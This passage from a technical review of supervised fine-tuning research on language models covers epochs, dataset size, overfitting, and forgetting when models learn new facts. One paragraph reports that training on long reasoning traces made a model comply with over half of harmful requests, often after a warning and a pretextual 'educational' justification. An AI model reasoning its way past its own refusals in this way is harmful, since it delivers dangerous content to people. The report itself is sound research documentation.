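The second and third runs processed the same number of examples in the same number of steps. Eight passes through about 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,480 on all four tests, by 13 to 14 points on AIME and GPQA. This result, from a larger model and a different dataset, supports that of Kopiczko and colleagues.

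The last two rows show that the number of steps matters little by itself. Both runs went through the same 20,480 examples once, and the one that took eight times as many steps scored only 2 to 6 points higher.

The first run did best, and the researchers attribute its lead over the second to its more varied data. They may be right, but the first run's batches were also eight times larger, so it processed eight times as many examples. The comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of the extra computation. An eighth of the data was still enough for most of the gain, producing 47 of the 51 points on AIME.

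### When overfitting does appear

To find out when long training becomes harmful, the researchers extended it to 16 epochs, removed the usual decline in the learning rate, and finally doubled the rate as well. These are the scores at the end of each run:

| Schedule | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 epochs, declining rate | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 16 epochs, declining rate | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
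| 16 epochs, constant rate | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 epochs, constant doubled rate | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Doubling the number of epochs did little harm as long as the learning rate declined. With a constant rate, instruction-following got worse late in training, much as it did when O'Neill and colleagues kept the rate constant on their support data. Only the most aggressive schedule caused a broad collapse. That run scored 56.7 on AIME and 51.3 on LiveCodeBench after four epochs, but ended with a lower programming score than the untrained model.

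Some of its checkpoints had also gone back to writing extremely long answers, but unfinished answers don't explain the whole decline. At step 1,120, its answers to programming problems averaged 13,100 tokens, close to the default model's 12,500, yet it solved 35% of the problems instead of 55%. The model had become worse at the tasks, which is the kind of overfitting that matters to users. This happened only when a high learning rate that never declined was combined with many epochs.

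### Data, model strength and safety

Longer training doesn't make up for poor data. The researchers replaced the traces with human-written solutions to the same problems. These solutions were short and sometimes skipped steps. After eight epochs, the programming score of Qwen3-14B-Base had dropped from 37.5 to 20.4, and its mathematics scores were slightly below where they started. Since wrong traces did no harm in the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, a correct final answer may matter less than a complete line of reasoning.

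Training on traces with surprisingly narrow content can also help. In another run, the training data came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using simple arithmetic to reach a target. The 14-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 14.7 to 41.7, although the game involves no geometry or number theory beyond basic operations. The model must already have known the necessary mathematics, so the gain is good evidence that the traces draw out existing ability.

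A weak base model therefore has less ability for fine-tuning to draw out. Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained nothing on AIME from the standard mathematics traces, and its GPQA score fell from 14.3 to 9.4. Even after eight epochs, its GPQA answers averaged about 28,000 tokens, so it had learned to write at the length of the traces but not to finish. However, its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 22.0 to 33.7. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved substantially in mathematics but less consistently elsewhere.

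SFT doesn't always produce this kind of transfer. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic multi-step questions about people. The model scored 90% on familiar chains of relations but 18% when a chain contained a relation absent from training.

Training on long traces also made models less safe. Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with about a fifth of the harmful requests in a standard test before training, and with more than half after eight epochs. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning caused only a small increase, so the reasoning seems to be responsible. The trained model often began with a warning, then offered a justification, such as an educational purpose, and then gave the harmful answer.

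The researchers suggest that the traces strengthen a habit of persisting through obstacles, and that the model then treats its own reasons for refusing as obstacles. Stopping early probably wouldn't avoid most of this damage, since compliance averaged 45% across all the tested checkpoints. Reasoning scores were rising at the same time, so developers would have to measure safety separately.

### Comparison with the two-stage claim

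For long traces, these results contradict the claim that training after a brief early stage mostly does harm. The early stage harmed Qwen3-14B-Base, and most of the model's gains outside mathematics came after the first epoch. Kopiczko and colleagues' best models had nearly memorized their training data.

The two papers' results conflict only when training is measured in epochs, not in steps or examples. Zhang and colleagues give the first 1,000 steps as an example of the useful stage, and the eight-epoch run lasted only 640 steps, so its entire fall and recovery would fit inside that stage. With batches of 64, 1,000 steps process 64,000 examples, more than any run by Kopiczko and colleagues. But if Zhang and colleagues trained on all 58,000 GoEmotions comments, their 1,000 steps were just over one epoch, and what they call overfitting began roughly when the model started to see comments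 again. On long traces, much of the benefit came after the first epoch.

The studies agree more about data. Zhang and colleagues regard removing noise as the main use of SFT, and write that a small number of examples is enough to remove much of it. They also count strengthening good existing patterns among SFT's benefits, which is close to the idea that traces draw out existing abilities. Olmo3-7B needed only 400 examples to reach 38%, but it had to train on each one 128 times. A developer who followed both parts of the two-stage advice, using a small dataset and a short run, would have missed nearly all of that gain.

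Quanshi Zhang is an author of both the April study and the May study of interactions, and Qihan Ren, who led the April study, also led the group's 2024 work on two-phase training. Neither paper cites the other. The findings needn't be inconsistent, because the experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Zhang and colleagues | *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* | Kopiczko and colleagues |
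|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Finished assistants | Base models | Base models |
| Training data | Emotion labels, legal questions, general instructions | Mostly long mathematics traces | Long traces on mixed subjects |
| Trained weights | Small added matrices (LoRA) | Apparently all | Apparently all |
| Most epochs | 30 | 16 | 256 |
| Outcome | Interactions affecting the first response token | Task scores and safety | Task scores |

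The kind of response in the training data probably matters a great deal. In the April study, researchers tested this directly by deleting the reasoning from the mathematics traces and keeping only the short final solutions. Qwen3-14B-Base then made 91% of its eventual gain in general answer quality, as scored by a reward model, within the first 40 steps, and its instruction-following never collapsed. This looks much more like a brief useful stage, but later training still did no visible harm. Between steps 40 and 640, the model's IFEval score rose from 66.8 to 71.7 and its GPQA score from 44.4 to 48.3.

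The studies also measured different outcomes. The biggest improvement on long traces was learning to finish an answer, which happens thousands of tokens after the one token that the interaction study measured. Noise-like interactions could multiply at that first token while the model got much better at finishing its answers.

The starting model may account for some of the rest, since a model already trained as an assistant has learned to end its responses. LoRA's role is harder to judge because none of these studies compares it with full fine-tuning on long traces.

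Researchers could settle part of this without training anything new by calculating interactions at steps 20, 80 and 640 from the April team's released checkpoints and comparing them with the known scores. GPQA accuracy rose from 46% to 63% between steps 80 and 640. If noise-like interactions also increased over those steps, they would be a poor guide to when training should stop.

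## Whether a short useful stage means a small dataset is enough

Zhang and colleagues never trained a model on two different amounts of the same data. They infer from the length of the useful stage that large datasets may add little, and they don't spell out the steps in between. The conclusion would follow from these four premises:

1. Useful change ends after a certain number of steps.
2. That number is the same however many distinct examples the dataset contains.
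3. What the model has learned by then is also the same however many distinct examples it contains.
4. Training after that point harms the tasks people care about.

A larger dataset can help by making the useful stage longer, by making it more productive, or by supplying new examples after it ends. Each of the last three premises rules out one of these possibilities. The fourth premise is stronger than necessary, because the argument only requires that later training do no good. The first premise depends on the interaction measurements. Suppose those measurements are right and the useful stage lasts about 1,000 steps.

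### From steps to examples

With 64 examples in a batch, 1,000 steps make 64,000 presentations (single uses of an example). The number of passes through the data depends on the dataset's size. Hugging Face's *GoEmotions* page lists 43,410 training examples out of 58,009 comments, and TensorFlow's *databricks_dolly* page lists 15,014 examples for Dolly-15k. *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the legal dataset, reports 9,534 questions with one correct option and 7,001 with several. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they used only the training split of GoEmotions, so the table shows both cases.

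| Dataset | Examples | Steps per pass | Passes in 1,000 steps | Steps in 30 passes | Step at which the learning rate peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, training split | 43,410 | 678 | 1.5 | 20,348 | 2,035 |
| GoEmotions, all comments | 58,009 | 906 | 1.1 | 27,192 | 2,719 |
| Unilaw-R1-Data | 16,535 | 258 | 3.9 | 7,751 | 775 |
| Dolly-15k | 15,014 | 235 | 4.3 | 7,038 | 704 |

In every run, the model had seen the whole dataset at least once by step 1,000. So these runs don't show a model completing the useful stage on a small part of the data. They might show this if the stage was much shorter than 1,000 steps. For instance, if it ended at step 150 on Dolly-15k, the model would have needed at most 9,600 examples to complete it.

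The table also shows that no model was trained on a new example after step 906. The other 29 of the 30 passes repeated the same examples, and they include all training after step 1,000. The noise-like interactions that emerged late could therefore come from repeating examples, from training for a long time, or from both. If repetition causes them, a larger dataset would postpone them.

The amount of training in 1,000 steps depends on the size of the dataset. The learning rate rises during the first three passes through the data, which are always a tenth of the run, so it peaks after far fewer steps on a small dataset. The learning rates over the first 1,000 steps add up to about 650 times the peak rate for Dolly-15k and about 250 times for the GoEmotions training split, so the parameters could move more than twice as far on Dolly-15k.

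Converting a number of steps into a dataset size also requires a batch size. If all four premises were true, nobody would need more than 64,000 distinct examples with batches of 64, or 256,000 with batches of 256. Even the smaller limit is several times the size of InstructGPT's SFT dataset, so showing that a few thousand examples are enough would need stronger premises.

### Whether the stage has a fixed length

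Nobody seems to have measured how the length of the denoising stage depends on dataset size. Other signs of overfitting follow the number of passes through the data more closely than the number of steps. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, validation loss was lowest after about two passes whether the dataset had 5,000 examples or 15,000, so the loss began to rise at a later step on the larger one. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B had memorized nearly all its training tokens after 16 passes, whether it was trained on 200 examples or 3,200, although the larger set took 16 times as many steps.

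There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Shen, Gao and Ma (2022), in *On Optimal Early Stopping*, work out when to stop training a linear model with $d$ parameters on $n$ examples whose labels contain random errors of variance $\sigma^2$. The model starts at zero, and $\theta^*$ stands for the true parameters. Time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, for small steps. When there are many more examples than parameters, the expected error on new data, apart from the unavoidable part, is approximately

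$$e^{-2t}\,\|\theta^*\|^2 + (1-e^{-t})^2\,\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the part of the true pattern that the model hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks with time. The second is the label noise that the model has fitted, and it grows. Their sum is smallest at

$$t_{\text{opt}} = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{n\,\|\theta^*\|^2}{d\,\sigma^2}\right).$$

More examples make the second term smaller, so the best time to stop training comes later. If $\|\theta^*\|^2$ equals $\sigma^2$, that time is 2.4 with ten examples per parameter and 4.6 with a hundred.

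When there are far fewer examples than parameters, the best time is instead about

$$t_{\text{opt}} \approx \frac{n}{d}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is proportional to $n$. Ten times as many examples then justify ten times as many steps, or the same number of passes. Fine-tuning is closer to this case, since even LoRA trains millions of numbers on what may be only thousands of examples. A pretrained language model is very different from a linear model that starts at zero, of course, but Shen and colleagues report that the best stopping time also rises with dataset size in deep image classifiers.

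The end of denoising and the start of overfitting could have different causes. A model might need a few hundred steps to learn an answer format, whatever the size of the dataset. Suppose denoising always takes 400 steps and overfitting always begins after two passes. On Dolly-15k, two passes end at step 469, so overfitting would begin only 69 steps after denoising ends. On a million examples, two passes end at step 31,250, which leaves more than 30,000 steps in between. Experiments on small datasets can't show what a model learns during those steps, so the apparent two-stage pattern could be partly a result of dataset size.

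Zhang and colleagues could get a first indication from their existing runs. They trained the same two Qwen models on GoEmotions and on the legal questions, which have less than half as many examples. If denoising ended at the same step on both datasets, that would support the idea that it lasts a fixed number of steps, but only weakly, because the tasks and the learning rates at each step also differ.

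### Two runs that stop at step 1,000

Suppose two copies of a model train for 1,000 steps with batches of 64 and the same learning-rate schedule. One sees 64,000 different examples once each, and the other sees 1,000 examples 64 times each. Which copy is better?

The interaction results don't show whether a small dataset is enough. Both copies might have lost the same noise-like interactions by step 1,000 and still have learned very different amounts. Suppose the task is to label emotions, and one emotion accounts for 0.2% of comments. The first copy sees about 128 examples of that emotion, while the second sees only about two distinct examples and has a 14% chance of seeing none. Repeating the other 998 or so comments won't teach the second copy that emotion, although a pretrained model may recognize it anyway.

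Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on the task and the measure. O'Neill and colleagues got a lower validation loss in all 12 comparisons when they replaced repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones, keeping the total number of presentations equal. On long reasoning traces, however, Kopiczko and colleagues got higher accuracy from repeats.

The interaction measure could also miss the difference on the legal dataset. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their own model on responses averaging 723 tokens of reasoning and 228 tokens of answer. Every response starts with the same marker, which opens the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues measured only the first response token, and if they kept this format, that token was identical in every example. A model can learn to produce it from very few examples, so the measure would give the same result whether or not the model had learned any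 law.

### Whether later training does harm

The late interactions mostly cancel out and, according to Zhang and colleagues, "contribute only marginally" to predicting the target token. If so, the later stage would waste computing time without making the model worse, unless the interactions don't cancel out on some real prompts.

Extra passes can do some harm. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that validation loss was lowest before the third pass on three sets of 820, 1,890 and 5,000 programming examples. On the smallest set, the loss was 0.409 after one pass, 0.389 after two, 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five. On the MBPP+ benchmark, the model scored 1.2 points lower after three passes than after two, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.4. That drop is small, while some models trained on long traces gained a great deal from many more passes.

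But these are all effects of repetition. A developer with a million examples doesn't have to repeat any of them, and fresh examples might still help after the denoising stage. The seven runs don't test this, because all of them had run out of fresh examples by step 1,000.

### If fine-tuning only selects existing patterns

A better argument for small datasets doesn't depend on how long the useful stage lasts. If pretraining has already given the model the patterns it needs, SFT only has to select the right ones, which takes much less information than learning them from scratch. Zhang and colleagues and Kopiczko and colleagues both describe SFT partly in these terms.

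A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the model has $K$ possible ways of answering, one of which always gives the right answer, and training picks any that agrees with every example. A standard result in learning theory guarantees that the chosen one is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new prompts, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples is at least

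$$n = \frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a million possibilities and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 1%, 1,842 examples are enough. Doubling the number of possibilities adds only 69 examples. By contrast, if a task requires 10,000 unrelated facts that the model has never encountered, the training set has to contain all of them.

Real models don't choose from a fixed list, but the comparison leads to several predictions:

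- Scores should rise quickly with the first examples and then flatten.
- Different random samples of a few thousand examples should produce models that behave much alike, with nearly the same preserved interactions.
- Stronger base models should need fewer examples.
- More examples should keep helping when the task depends on information missing from pretraining, such as a company's private refund rules.

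Some results fit the first prediction. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model made most of its improvement with 10% to 25% of the training data. This supports the prediction only modestly, because returns also often diminish when a model is learning something new. Testing the other predictions would better distinguish between selecting and learning.

Selection could still require a large dataset. An assistant has to respond well to many kinds of request, and examples of polite conversation may not help it choose how to write a database query. If there were 500 kinds of request and each needed 2,000 examples, the developer would need a million examples. The argument for a small dataset is therefore more convincing for a single narrow task than for turning a base model into a general assistant.

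### An experiment that would test the inference

The experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues is a good model for a direct test, because they used nested datasets and equal numbers of steps. They didn't track interactions, though. GoEmotions would be a suitable task, because its answers are short and easy to check. At a batch size of 64, one pass over its training split is over by step 678, so researchers would need smaller batches to have fresh examples left after the denoising stage. With batches of 16, four runs of 2,560 steps could look like this:

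| Distinct examples | Passes | First pass ends at step | Second pass ends at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 64 | 40 | 80 |
| 2,560 | 16 | 160 | 320 |
| 10,240 | 4 | 640 | 1,280 |
| 40,960 | 1 | 2,560 | not reached |

Each dataset would contain all the smaller ones, and all four runs would use the same learning rate at any given step. The researchers should repeat the four runs with several random draws, since a sample of 640 comments might be unusually good or bad. At 20 checkpoints per run, they would measure accuracy on the 5,427 test comments and calculate interactions for perhaps 100 of them. At 40 seconds per comment, calculating the interactions would take about 89 hours for each set of four runs.

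If the denoising stage lasts a fixed number of steps, interactions should stop disappearing at about the same step in all four runs. If its length depends on the number of passes over the data, it should end much sooner with 640 examples than with 10,240. The researchers could then compare accuracy at the end of the stage to see whether the model trained on 640 examples had learned as much as the one trained on 40,960. For this comparison, they should also train separate short runs that end where the stage ends, so that every model gets a complete learning-rate schedule.

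The single-pass run would show what happens later in training when no examples are repeated. If noise-like interactions multiplied in that run too and accuracy fell, the case against large datasets would be much stronger. If they multiplied only in the runs that repeated examples, the overfitting would come from having too little data. If they multiplied in every run while accuracy kept rising, they would be a poor reason to stop training or limit the dataset.

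The researchers should also test general instruction-following at each checkpoint and repeat the experiment on a task that requires new information. Even if 640 examples were enough to teach a model to label emotions, they might not be enough to teach it a long list of refund rules.

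## Evidence that few examples are enough and that more can do harm

The idea that a small fine-tuning dataset can be enough predates the work on interactions. In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities turned a base model into a capable assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. Later experiments found limits to that result, and a few found that adding examples made models worse.

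### A thousand curated examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, without any reinforcement learning. LIMA, the name of the resulting model, stands for "less is more for alignment". They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of response, and took their examples from these sources:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
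| Stack Exchange, scientific and technical forums | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other forums | 200 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 |
| A Reddit forum for short fiction | 150 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 |
| An existing collection of language tasks | 50 |

Training ran for 15 epochs in batches of 32, or about 469 steps. Validation loss was not useful for choosing a checkpoint, because the answers improved while the loss rose. The checkpoint was instead chosen by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, when the model had seen each example five to ten times.

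People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, and Google Bard's in 58%. LIMA also beat a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. But the datasets differed in quality as well as size, since a language model had generated the Alpaca examples.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of quantity. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of Stack Exchange examples, and ChatGPT graded its answers from 1 to 6. Making the dataset up to 16 times as large neither raised nor clearly lowered the grade, while filtering the examples for quality raised it by half a point. The larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the extra training didn't help here either.

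Adding examples of a missing kind did help. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45% to 76%. A dataset can therefore have plenty of one kind of example and too few of another.

LIMA proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain these results, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. This is an early version of the argument that SFT only selects existing patterns. LIMA's evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from ratings, which can depend on an answer's style as well as its content.

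### Style comes before reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models for three epochs on 100 to 10,000 examples per task. Scores kept rising with dataset size, roughly as a power law.

They also had GPT-4o classify mistakes on mathematics problems and on questions that require several facts. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the datasets grew to their full sizes of 7,500 and 2,700 examples. A model that formats its answers well after 100 examples can therefore still get much better at reasoning with more data.

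In another of their experiments, two Llama-3-8B models each trained on 1,000 examples that differed only in content. One model used LIMA's examples and the other used examples of the task itself. GPT-4o also judged which model's answers were better. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
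| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 |
| Multi-fact questions (SubQA) | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

The first model scored poorly in mathematics because of the content of its data, not the quantity. About 85% of its answers were wrong, yet the judge preferred them most of the time. This weakens LIMA's original evidence, since a preference for LIMA's answers doesn't necessarily mean that they were correct.

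In the scaling experiment, the model also trained for longer on larger datasets, so the results show only that three passes through 100 examples are too few. Because repetition helps on long reasoning traces, 100 examples might have taught the model more over 30 epochs.

### A reply in terms of information

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that it never required performance to reach its ceiling after a few examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes this reply precise by asking how much information someone must add to a pretrained model to reach a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the complexity is

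$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $P$ is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training examples or added weights it contains. The revised hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program if it can use a pretrained model, but would need a very long one otherwise.

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given accuracy, but any program that does so gives an upper limit. On GSM8K, the base models in the experiments solved fewer than 30% of the problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter version to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, at about 151 kilobytes, added 6.2 points to reach 78.4%, and much larger programs brought little further improvement.

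This reply is consistent with the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues, because reaching a higher target can require much more information. But it makes the hypothesis less useful for choosing a dataset size, because a developer who wants those last six points may still need many examples even if the hypothesis is true.

A short program doesn't imply a small dataset. A program that stores a small set of LoRA weights can be short even if finding those weights took 100,000 examples, because the definition doesn't count the work of finding the program. Programs that store compressed training examples are more relevant, since each example makes them longer. At intermediate lengths, these programs gave the best scores, which is better evidence that training on modest datasets can achieve a lot.

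### When a quarter of the data was nearly enough

In the September 2026 experiment, Qwen3-8B had to compare two accounts of the same event or topic and list the clauses that agree, conflict or appear in only one account. The full training set contained 16,916 pairs of texts. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* uses an F1 score, which falls when a model misses correct items or lists wrong ones.

Training on a quarter of the data, about 4,230 pairs, raised the score for agreeing clauses from 40.7 to 57.8, and the score for conflicting clauses from 18.5 to 47.9. The full set raised them to 60.0 and 50.8. The quarter therefore produced about 90% of the gain on both, and the other 12,700 pairs added two or three points. Even a tenth of the data produced a large improvement.

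The original model already had part of the skill, so fine-tuning had less to teach it than one might infer from its low starting scores. When the researchers showed it two clauses and asked how they were related, it scored 87 on agreement and 75 on conflict, but it was much worse at finding the relevant clauses in complete texts. This fits the idea that SFT selects and organizes existing abilities.

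The extra data did no harm here, and a gain of two or three points may justify using it in some applications. More passes through the smaller datasets might also have narrowed the gap.

### Learning facts that are new to the model

Evidence of harm comes mainly from factual questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) kept the dataset size fixed and varied how many of its facts the model already knew. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, on short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

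They tested what the model knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of example questions and answers in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was right. They divided the known facts into three groups, based on whether the most likely answer was right with every set, with only some sets, or with none, so that only random samples were right.

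The researchers trained a separate model on each kind of fact. They stopped some runs at the best score on held-out questions, usually after five to ten epochs, and continued others to 50 epochs. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in pretraining.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
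|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Training on unknown facts for 50 epochs made the model fail on 44% of the facts it had known best. Training on familiar facts for the same number of epochs did almost no damage. Long training and repetition therefore did substantial harm only when the facts were unfamiliar. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because every dataset was the same size.

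The timing resembles the two stages of Zhang and colleagues. In mixed datasets, the model learned most of the familiar examples first, and its test accuracy peaked before it had learned many of the unfamiliar ones. As it learned those, accuracy declined. A regression across all the mixtures and epochs gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

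where $N$ is the size of the dataset and the other two counts are the examples of each kind that the model has learned. Learning new facts that make up 10% of the dataset goes with a loss of about 0.8 points.

Early stopping avoided most of this damage. Deleting all the unknown facts from a mixed dataset barely changed the early-stopped model's accuracy, so those examples had neither helped nor hurt much up to that point. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer over 40% of the test questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8% from the early stop to the 50th epoch.

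But stopping early also prevents the model from learning most of the new facts, so it doesn't help if the purpose was to teach them.

### Why new facts displace old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, April 2026), a follow-up, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts reached 93% accuracy on other well-known facts within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed around 96%.

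The researchers then varied the number and content of the new facts separately, using invented facts about either entities with plausible names, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, or random strings of characters. Even a million new facts about random strings caused almost no forgetting, but forgetting increased sharply with the number of new facts about plausibly named entities. The number of new facts therefore mattered only when they resembled facts already in the model.

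Interference between similar facts explains the difference between the made-up city names and the random strings better than two other explanations do. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can change what the model answers about Milan, presumably because it represents both as cities. If the model were running out of capacity, a million new facts should have displaced old ones whatever the names looked like. If it were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, the random strings should have taught that habit too.

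It also suggests a way to add facts without losing others. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and added a penalty for moving away from that copy's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}.$$

The second term measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. With this penalty, called self-distillation, the model learned the new facts almost as well and lost only about 2 points on old ones. LoRA was much less effective and left accuracy close to that of ordinary SFT. This matters here because Zhang and colleagues used LoRA throughout.

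In a test on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, standard SFT did less damage. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% before fine-tuning to 79.5% at the end, although the best checkpoint across all runs reached 86.9%. Self-distillation ended at 85.2%, and judges also rated its general answers slightly higher. Some fine-tuning therefore made the model better at using its knowledge, but further training without a safeguard cancelled the gain.

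### When 1,920 examples did worse than 240

Ye, Yang and colleagues at Fudan University varied the number of examples in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025). They fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on questions about places and tested them without documents to consult. They sorted the training facts into five groups by how often the original model completed them correctly across 21 phrasings, with ten attempts at each.

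In one study, models trained on 1,920 examples scored up to 13.69 points lower in accuracy than models trained on 240. Part of that gap is due to the content of the data, not its size, because the larger dataset held facts the model never got right and the smaller one held facts it got right a quarter to half of the time. When both datasets contained facts that Llama-3-8B never got right, accuracy was 8.86 points lower with the larger one.

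The models the researchers used for a later analysis show how much the effect depends on familiarity. The table gives Llama-3-8B's percentage accuracy, averaged over five groups of test questions. The last two columns show its best score after the researchers reset some of its parameters to their original values.

| Original model's success on training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 240, after resetting | 1,920, after resetting |
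|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 55.4 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 58.7 |

Most of the harm is in the first two rows. The larger dataset made little difference with half-familiar facts and helped slightly with the most familiar ones. Ye and colleagues also found that performance peaked at different dataset sizes for different models and training settings, so 240 isn't a general optimum.

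The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more steps. Every run was a single epoch with a batch size of 8, so 240 examples took 30 steps and 1,920 took 240. The harm could come from more unfamiliar facts, more steps, or both. Training on 240 examples for eight epochs would have helped separate the two effects.

No model saw an example twice, so repetition can't be responsible. Fresh examples don't always prevent overfitting, because they can do damage if they contain the wrong kind of content. Here the damage occurred well before step 1,000.

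The damage came earlier than in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, who saw little harm until the model had learned the new facts. Llama-3-8B had already lost much of its accuracy on other questions when it could answer only 17% of its 1,920 unfamiliar training questions correctly after fine-tuning. The two studies used different models, learning rates and test sets, and neither study explains the discrepancy.

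### Resetting the changed parameters

To find out what the extra training had done, Ye and colleagues compared each parameter before and after fine-tuning. If $p_i$ is its original value and $s_i$ its new one, the relative change is

$$r_i = \frac{|s_i - p_i|}{|p_i|}.$$

They ranked the parameters by this number and reset those that had changed most. The top 1% accounted for about 70% of the total relative change, and the top 20% for about 92%. Resetting the top 20% raised the accuracy of the worst model in the table from 45.0% to 54.8%. For the model trained on half-familiar facts, resetting them even improved accuracy on the training questions, from 83% to 89%.

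The researchers conclude that up to 90% of parameter updates don't improve the model's knowledge. But this percentage is a share of the total relative change, not of the parameters, and relative change exaggerates changes to parameters near zero. A parameter that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has changed by 200%, while one that goes from 0.10 to 0.11 has changed by only 10%, although it moved 50 times as far.

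Many of the other changes were necessary. Resetting 40% of the parameters reduced two of the five models trained on 1,920 examples to 22% and 7% accuracy, and resetting 60% reduced all five to below 2%. Resetting is best seen as partly undoing the fine-tuning, which helps when the fine-tuning has changed the model too much.

Resetting also changes the conclusion about dataset size. Afterward, the larger dataset gave the better score in three of the five rows, by 4 points for the most familiar facts. The researchers appear to have compared different amounts of resetting on the test questions, so the scores may be slightly too high. Still, the extra examples seem to have taught the models something useful that the other changes obscured.

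### A theory of interference

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) derives conditions under which a fine-tuning dataset can be too large. The model it studies solves linear regression problems rather than processing language. Each example contains $n$ input vectors $x$ and their outputs $y = \langle w, x\rangle$, from which the model must infer the hidden weights $w$. Pretraining covers some directions in the input space well and others poorly, and fine-tuning is meant to improve the model on the poorly covered ones.

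With $B$ fine-tuning examples, training leads to the solution

$$V_* = -\eta\,\Omega\Phi^{+} - \Gamma_0^{-1}(I - \Phi\Phi^{+}).$$

The matrix $\Gamma_0^{-1}$ contains what the model learned in pretraining. $\Omega$ and $\Phi$ come from the fine-tuning examples, $\Phi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi$, and $\eta$ is the fraction of the remaining distance to the answer that each step of a worked solution covers. The product $\Phi\Phi^{+}$ projects onto the directions that the examples span. Fine-tuning replaces the pretrained solution in those directions and leaves it unchanged in all others.

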